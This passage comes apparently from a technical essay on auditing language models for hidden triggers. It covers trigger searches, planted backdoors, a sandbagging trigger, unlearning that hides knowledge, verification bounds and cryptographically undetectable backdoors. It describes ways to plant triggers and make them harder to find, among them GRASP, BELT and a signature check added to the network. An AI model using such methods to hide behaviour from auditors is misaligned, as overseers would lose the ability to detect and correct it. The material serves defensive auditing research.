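Graham and colleagues also suspected that the probability of an answer was too indirect a target. For the auditing model, they trained a linear probe, a direction in the internal state along which inputs with the trigger score high and inputs without it score low. When they used EPO to target this direction instead of the answer's probability, the resulting texts made the model sandbag in nearly 100% of cases.

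This is encouraging for feature searches, because a feature is also a direction in the internal state. However, the probe came from labelled examples of the trigger, and a tester who has such examples doesn't need a search. An SAE feature with a promising label may point in quite a different direction from the probe. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found a similar dependence on knowing the trigger in *Ghost Hunt*, where they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

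### Reading a trigger from the weights

De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted something closer to a feature. They trained rank-1 adapters, small additions to a model's weights that change how it responds to a single direction. If a layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*, the adapter changes the result from *Wh* to

*Wh* + (*a* · *h*) *b*

Here *a* is the read direction, and the rest of the block turns *b* into the write direction. The number *a* · *h* corresponds to a feature's pre-activation. When it is high enough, the adapter pushes the model towards a payload, a short list of related words.

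Of the 48 adapters, 32 had a thematic trigger such as "Norway", "violin" or "dog", and 16 had a three-digit code. After "travelled to Norway", for example, one model continued with "rage, hate, destroy". Another responded to the code 864 with words about Sleeping Beauty. The training data also included ordinary sentences and near misses, to train each adapter to respond only to its own trigger. Thematic adapters produced their payload on 97.7% of new prompts with the trigger and 2% of control sentences. Numeric adapters did so on 95.3% of prompts with the right code and 0.1% of those with other codes.

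For each read direction, the trained generator wrote 16 short texts meant to match it. The trigger was named in 69% of the texts for thematic triggers and in none of the texts for codes. A corpus search that took the 16 best matches from up to 10 million short passages reached 49% for thematic triggers and 5% for codes.

These figures make the two methods look easier to compare than they are. Corpus search covered only half of the thematic adapters. Also, reversing the signs of both *a* and *b* leaves the adapter unchanged, so a tester can't tell from the weights which sign of *a* matches the trigger. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used whichever sign named the trigger more often. With both signs pooled, the generator's figure for thematic triggers falls from 69% to 35%, about half, so the wrong sign contributes almost nothing. A tester could write texts for both signs, which would double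 the work.

The 69% is also an average over texts, while recall is the share of triggers found. An adapter adds to the average only if at least one of its texts names the trigger, so at least 69% of the thematic adapters had such a text. The generator's recall with 16 texts is therefore between 69% and 100%.

For the codes, the write direction was more informative than the read direction. Texts generated from the write direction named the payload 21% of the time for numeric adapters and 85% of the time for thematic ones. A tester could therefore learn that some input makes the model write about Sleeping Beauty, but not which input.

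### Why a topic is easier to find than a code

Related subjects tend to have similar directions in a model's internal state. A text about Oslo or fjords probably raises *a* · *h* somewhat for the Norway adapter, so an optimiser that starts from a text about travel can increase it step by step. The generator can instead identify a new direction for Norway by its similarity to directions from its training.

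An arbitrary code gives the search much less help. Near-miss codes set off the payload 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for other codes, so the search gets only a weak signal when it is close. The number 864 also has no connection to the rest of the model's knowledge.

Here, a tester who suspects a three-digit code can try all 1,000. One pass through the list would find the right code about 95% of the time. About one wrong code (0.1% of 999) would also work as a trigger, which would be a counterexample to an inactivity claim too. Trying each code in several different sentences would find the right one in most of the remaining 5% of cases. But the tester must already suspect a code and know roughly how it appears in a message, and each extra digit multiplies the work by ten.

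The corpus search scored only 5%, even though every three-digit number almost certainly occurs somewhere in the 10 million passages. If the correct code is rarely among the 16 best matches, passages without it must have matched the read direction more closely. A direction's trigger is therefore not always its strongest match, and a tester who reads only the top few examples may miss it.

Later experiments show that optimisers can recover some phrases of several tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), a method for reconstructing triggers, on text classifiers. CSO did much better than older methods, most of all on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied CSO to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in which a trigger makes answers longer.

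| Trigger | CSO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |

The totals grow with the length of the trigger, so they probably count tokens over ten runs. If so, 24 of 30 means between four and eight of the ten runs recovered the whole phrase. The baseline often found about ten of the 30 tokens, as it would if it recovered one word in each run, perhaps "seriously", and missed the other two. ContextBench's zeros therefore apply to particular methods and passwords, and a better optimiser can recover more. But these triggers are common English words, so the results don't show that CSO could recover a random code.

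*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes two ways of planting a trigger that make it harder to find without making it less effective. GRASP narrows the range of nearby inputs that also work, which makes gradients less useful. BELT trains the model to ignore variants of the trigger. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' near misses probably had a similar effect, so a feature that a model learned in ordinary training may be easier to activate than their adapters.

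*BadLLM-TG* (2026) first works out which label a classifier's backdoor produces, then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers for that one classifier. Someone testing a chosen feature could skip the first step because they already know the target.

### How much a failed search should change our minds

Once researchers have measured a search's recall, they can work out how much its failure should reduce their suspicion. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that some input in the set activates the feature, and let *r* be the search's recall. A search can fail in two ways:

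- No activating input exists. This has a probability of 1 − *q*, and the search is then certain to fail.
- An activating input exists and the search misses it. This has a probability of *q*(1 − *r*).

After a failure, the probability that an activating input exists is the second number divided by the sum of both:

*q*(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)] = *q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *qr*)

If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.89, which is the trained generator's average success rate with eight texts on SAE features, this is 0.055/0.555, or about 0.10. If *r* is zero, the failed search leaves it at 0.5. The table shows the result for other values.

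| Recall | Example | If *q* was 10% | If *q* was 50% | If *q* was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | Generator, eight texts, all SAE features | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.62 | Generator, eight texts, rarest quarter | 4% | 28% | 77% |
| 0.05 | One EPO run, "flower" | 9.5% | 49% | 89.5% |
| 0 | EPO, two- and three-word passwords | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A reader who began almost certain that the feature had a trigger should still think a trigger as likely as not after the best search in the table fails. The starting probability *q* is a judgement that people will disagree about, but researchers can measure recall, so it makes sense to spend effort on recall.

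### Choosing triggers to plant

The recall in the formula must be the recall on the kind of trigger the tester fears. Suppose the parcel company wants to know whether anything makes its assistant's auditor feature activate. It makes 40 copies of the assistant and plants a trigger for the feature in each. In 20 copies the trigger is a situation, such as a delivery record that changes for no reason. In the other 20 it is an arbitrary reference number. The people running the search, who don't know the triggers, find 18 of the situations and none of the numbers.

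The company starts with *q* at 50% and considers both kinds of trigger equally likely. Its average recall is 0.45, so the formula gives 0.275/0.775, or about 35%, after a failed search of the real assistant. The two kinds of trigger contribute very unequally to this figure:

| Possibility | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 50% | 65% |
| A situation | 25% | 3% |
| A reference number | 25% | 32% |

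The failed search has almost ruled out a situation as the trigger and made a reference number slightly more likely. Repeating the search would now be nearly useless, because it is poor at finding the triggers that remain plausible. The company would learn more by listing the reference numbers its systems use and running them through the assistant.

Small samples add further uncertainty. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted situations, its true recall could be as low as about 72% at the usual 95% confidence. For a company that feared only situations, this lower recall would raise the probability of a trigger after a failed search from 9% to 22%. None of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' 16 codes appeared in the generator's texts, which is compatible with a recall of up to 17%. Even at 17%, a failed search lowers a starting probability of 50% only to 45%.

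A tester also can't multiply the miss rates of repeated runs as if the runs were independent, because the generator keeps failing on the same features. A batch of eight texts misses 11% of SAE features. If eight such batches failed independently, together they would miss only 0.11⁸ of the features, and their failure would lower a 50% starting probability that a feature can activate to about one in 50 million. The actual miss rate for 64 texts is 6.5%, which lowers that probability only to about 6%. Fifty failed EPO runs from the same opening sentence can't be treated as independent either.

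Using different methods helps if they miss different triggers. For example, adding corpus search to the generator would be worthwhile for numeric codes, on which the generator alone never succeeded. Running all the methods on the same planted models shows how much they gain together. The fraction of triggers that at least one method finds is the recall of the combined search, and calculating it this way doesn't require assuming that the methods miss triggers independently.

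### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Training can also unintentionally create something like a trigger. Unlearning methods train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, and developers usually check the result with an exam such as WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. A model that scores near 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, appears to have forgotten the subject. The exam is in effect a search for the knowledge, and a low score means the search failed to find it.

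In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic Fellows project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and they describe mechanisms similar to backdoors. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

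In one group of models, text about cybersecurity acts as the trigger and disrupts the model's internal calculations. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam belong to this group. An exam of only cybersecurity questions tests such a model only while it is disrupted, so adding more of them would not help. In another group, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the model suppresses it near the output.

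Changes inside the models support this account. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some suppressed answers back to first place. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the internal state raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. An earlier experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, which 新智元 also describes, supports a similar conclusion. After they fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the missing facts, accuracy on other facts recovered to 88% of its original level, though nobody could have deduced those facts from the first set.

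A feature for hacking techniques could likewise be inactive on every question about hacking because the disruption occurs before the feature's layer. Restoring neurons can reveal this, but a counterexample still requires an input that activates the feature in the unmodified model. A question worded to avoid setting off the disruption might work.

In their other case study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. This shows what the fine-tuning changed without a search for the trigger, even if no test prompt contains it. In a blind test described by 新智元, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified 40% of the behaviours from the models' outputs, 61% when it could also steer along the main direction of the fine-tuning, and 75% when it also had information about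 neurons.

One of the models would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron information identified it in all three attempts.

These success rates may be too optimistic for behaviours that a model picks up during broad training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's internal states even at the first few tokens of random text, and that the shift reveals the subject. Planted backdoors usually come from such training. Some evidence suggests that comparing weights works more widely. Besides testing models with planted backdoors, *Watch the Weights* (2025) audited popular open models and traced several behaviours of the OLMo models to a set of chat transcripts in their training data.

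The comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, so it can't help if the model learned its trigger during pretraining. It also identifies what changed without supplying an activating input, though the changes can suggest inputs to try. If neurons for future dates and for food have both changed, a red team can write a message dated 2027 that asks for a recipe, and then measure the feature's activation.

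## What can and cannot be proved about inactivity

A search that finds no activating input may have missed one, however high its recall. A proof of inactivity rules this out with an upper bound on the feature's pre-activation that holds for every input in the set. Researchers can already compute such bounds for many neurons in small networks, but only over limited regions of inputs.

### Bounding a neuron over a region

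Suppose a ReLU neuron has the pre-activation *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1.5, and both inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. The pre-activation is highest when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, which gives 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The neuron is therefore inactive for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region.

This method is interval arithmetic. If each input *x*ᵢ lies between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, the upper limit on the pre-activation is

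Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ (over negative weights) + *b*

The limits for one layer then serve as the input ranges for the next.

In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact limit on a neuron's pre-activation if the inputs vary independently. Later layers combine values that depend on the same inputs, and interval arithmetic does not account for that dependence. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) − 0.5, which is always −0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLU terms as if they could take different values between 0 and 1, so its upper limit is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = +0.5. The proof fails even though the neuron never activates, so a failed proof is not evidence that an activating input exists.

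An exact verifier can solve this by splitting it into cases. If *x* is negative, both ReLUs output 0. Otherwise, both output *x* and cancel out. The pre-activation is −0.5 either way. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

### Stable neurons in small networks

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes an exact verifier and tests it on networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each image, every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a network with 4,804 ReLU neurons, an average of 3,130 were provably inactive for all such changes, 1,553 were provably active, and the other 121 might switch on or off. A network with the same layout but different training had only 875 provably inactive neurons, and verification took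 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5.

Each of these proofs covers every input near one image, but only those inputs. A neuron proved inactive near an image of a 3 may still be active on an image of a 7.

Exact verification can also measure a search's recall without planted triggers. Tjeng and colleagues determined, for every test image, whether changing each pixel by up to 0.4 could make one network misclassify it. Such a change existed for 22.9% of the test set, excluding images the network already got wrong. A standard gradient-based attack found one for 13.1%, a recall of 57%. Gradient search therefore missed many counterexamples even with pixels, which it can adjust smoothly.

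Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how interval arithmetic gets worse with depth. Their improved version of the method cancels matching terms that pass through neurons known to be always active. The table shows the average number of neurons that each method counted as unstable in one of their digit networks.

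| Layer | Exact verifier | Improved intervals | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 185.3 | 186.0 | 188.4 |
| 3 | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |

By the third layer, plain intervals give more than twice the true number of unstable neurons. Developers can reduce the problem during training. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty on unstable neurons, which cut their number to 16% of what it had been and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

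Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, find all the stable neurons over a given set of inputs by solving a single optimisation problem. This took minutes on image networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. They can then simplify the network without changing its output on any input in the set. Removing neurons that only looked dead in a scan would not carry that guarantee.

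### Attention, depth and the meaning of "text"

Attention makes such proofs harder because it multiplies values that both depend on the input, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out. It also uses softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, so its ranges can include combinations that don't sum to 1. For example, suppose it puts three attention weights between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, but the three lower limits already sum to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

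In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example and a method that tracks such constraints. They tried to prove that small changes to the input would not alter which token an attention head weights most heavily. In GPT-2 small, they succeeded in 70% of cases in the first layer and 48% in the second. Attacks found no counterexample in 73% and 78% of cases, so the share of cases neither proved nor refuted rose from 3% in the first layer to 30% in the second. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they succeeded in 41% of cases in the second layer, and each input took about 45 minutes.

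Beyond the first layer, the calculation isn't a strict proof because it includes an error estimate based on samples and multiplied by a safety factor. The regions also reach only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest alternative token, so no other text lies inside them. For someone who can send only tokens, the result covers a single prompt, which a tester could check by running it once.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies SAE features over regions large enough to contain synonyms. Verifiers can't yet track such a region through a whole model, so at each layer Ladner and Althoff build a region around the internal states that a sample of paraphrases produces, and start the proof there. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases whose states fall outside that region. For an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2, they tried to prove that a sentence's 20 strongest features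 would stay among the strongest, and succeeded for only two or three. Proving that a feature stays inactive would instead require an upper limit on its pre-activation.

That last calculation is easy for a single feature, but it is hard to know the range of states precisely enough. Suppose the parcel company's auditor feature has 2,048 weights, each either 0.022 or −0.022, and a pre-activation of −6 at the centre of the region. If each number in the state can vary by 0.2 in either direction, the pre-activation can rise by 2,048 × 0.022 × 0.2, or about 9. The upper limit is then 3, which is above the cut-off of 1.5. The pre-activation would reach that limit only if all 2,048 numbers shifted by the full 0.2, each in the direction that raises it. This may never happen with real text, but a proof has to rule it out.

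Ladner and Althoff hope to verify a whole model by connecting proofs for single blocks. This would require the range of outputs from each block to fit inside the region verified for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region is about five times too small.

Even a perfect verifier would need a formal description of the inputs, and natural text doesn't have one. A region of embeddings is a poor substitute because nobody can translate it back into a list of sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024) gives the example of a region meant to contain different ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. That region may also contain sentences that don't ask this, and a proof about the region would cover them too. The parcel company's fluency limit is a formal definition, but it depends on a language model's probabilities, so a proof would also have to account for how the model calculates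 them.

### Proofs that do work for language models

One simple limit covers prompts of any length and content. Many language models normalise the state before a block reads it, which rescales the *d* numbers so that their squares sum to *d*. If a neuron reads this normalised state, and we include the step's learned adjustments in *w* and *b*, then

*z* ≤ ‖*w*‖ √*d* + *b*

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights. GPT-2 small has a *d* of 768, so √*d* is about 27.7. A neuron with weights of length 1 and a constant of −30 can never have a pre-activation above −2.3. With a constant of −3, however, the limit is 24.7, which is useless. This method might prove that some dead features really are dead, but it can't help with a feature that activates on examples of sabotage. The claim that such a feature is inactive on every token string is already false, so any proof has to cover a narrower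 set.

A tester can run every input in a set if the set is small enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts, which is feasible because corpus scans have covered 10 billion tokens. There are 125 trillion three-token prompts, and running them all would take as much computation as 12,500 scans of that size, even if the tester reuses the computation for the first two tokens. Running every four-token prompt would take 50,000 times as much computation as running every three-token prompt.

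Restricting what users can send makes it feasible to test every possible input, even when inputs are longer. Suppose the parcel company replaces its free-text box with a form that offers 12 delivery statuses, 40 depots, 30 reasons and 365 dates. The company could run all 5,256,000 possible forms through the model in the exact format that it receives. If the auditor feature stays inactive on every one, the company has proved that reading a form never activates the feature. The assistant's replies would need a separate check.

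### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model makes it possible to prove something about it without trying every input. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. The models do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Proofs that use this knowledge are far shorter than proofs that try every input, but they guarantee less.

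| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves small errors in each part of the model. Gross and colleagues did not know how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst case.

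A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% still allows mistakes on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A similar guarantee for a feature would limit its activation rate but would not prove that it never activates. This limit would not have the 5% chance of error that a limit from sampling has, but the tester would need an exact description of the reference distribution.

Gross and colleagues wrote their proof strategies by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. In small story-writing models, this method gave a meaningful limit within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a simpler machine that is easier to test, but its formal guarantees cover only a restricted type of transformer.

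### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In some networks, some inputs activate the feature, but finding one is infeasible without a secret key. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a tiny change to their forms that guarantees approval. The paper proves two separate results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

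| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Answers to chosen inputs | All the weights and the training data |
| Which models | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, infeasible to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard or, for the ReLU version, the planted clique problem is |
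| What is infeasible without the key | Finding an input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Telling whether the model has a backdoor |

The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the network. This check takes over the output when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Reading the weights may reveal the check, but it doesn't help anyone produce a valid signature.

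In the white-box construction, the trainer follows the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because practical networks are usually trained further after random initialisation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to a large class of deep feedforward networks. Its backdoor makes it possible to find very different inputs with unusually similar outputs, which is not the same as activating a chosen feature.

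For a single named feature, the signature construction is the most relevant. Suppose the feature is the neuron that activates on a valid signature. Even if a tester has all the weights and knows which neuron to target, every efficient search for an activating input will fail. The key holder, however, can activate the neuron at will. Therefore, no efficient search can have high recall on every network. This doesn't prevent proofs of inactivity for other features. A correct verifier would not certify the signature neuron as inactive, because activating inputs exist. It would run out of time or report that it could not decide.

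None of this shows that a model trained in the ordinary way contains such a neuron. The constructions need a malicious trainer, and there is some evidence that training data alone can't produce a cryptographic trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attackers who can teach a model a trigger rule only through labelled examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is infeasible to learn from examples therefore can't get into the model this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender stayed at chance level on a rule of this kind.

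But Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to find the first one. A trigger can be easy to learn but very hard to find. For example, a model could memorise an eight-token reference code from ordinary training data, and a tester would have almost no chance of guessing it. The cryptographic results don't establish whether a tester could recover the code from the weights.

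Who trained the model therefore matters. If the parcel company bought its assistant from a supplier it doesn't trust, inspecting the auditor feature might not help, even if the feature is perfectly labelled. In the white-box construction for networks with cosine units, the backdoor reverses the sign of every hidden unit at once, so there is no single trigger feature to monitor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest controlling the training instead, by having the customer supply the random numbers and the trainer prove that it used them and followed the agreed algorithm.
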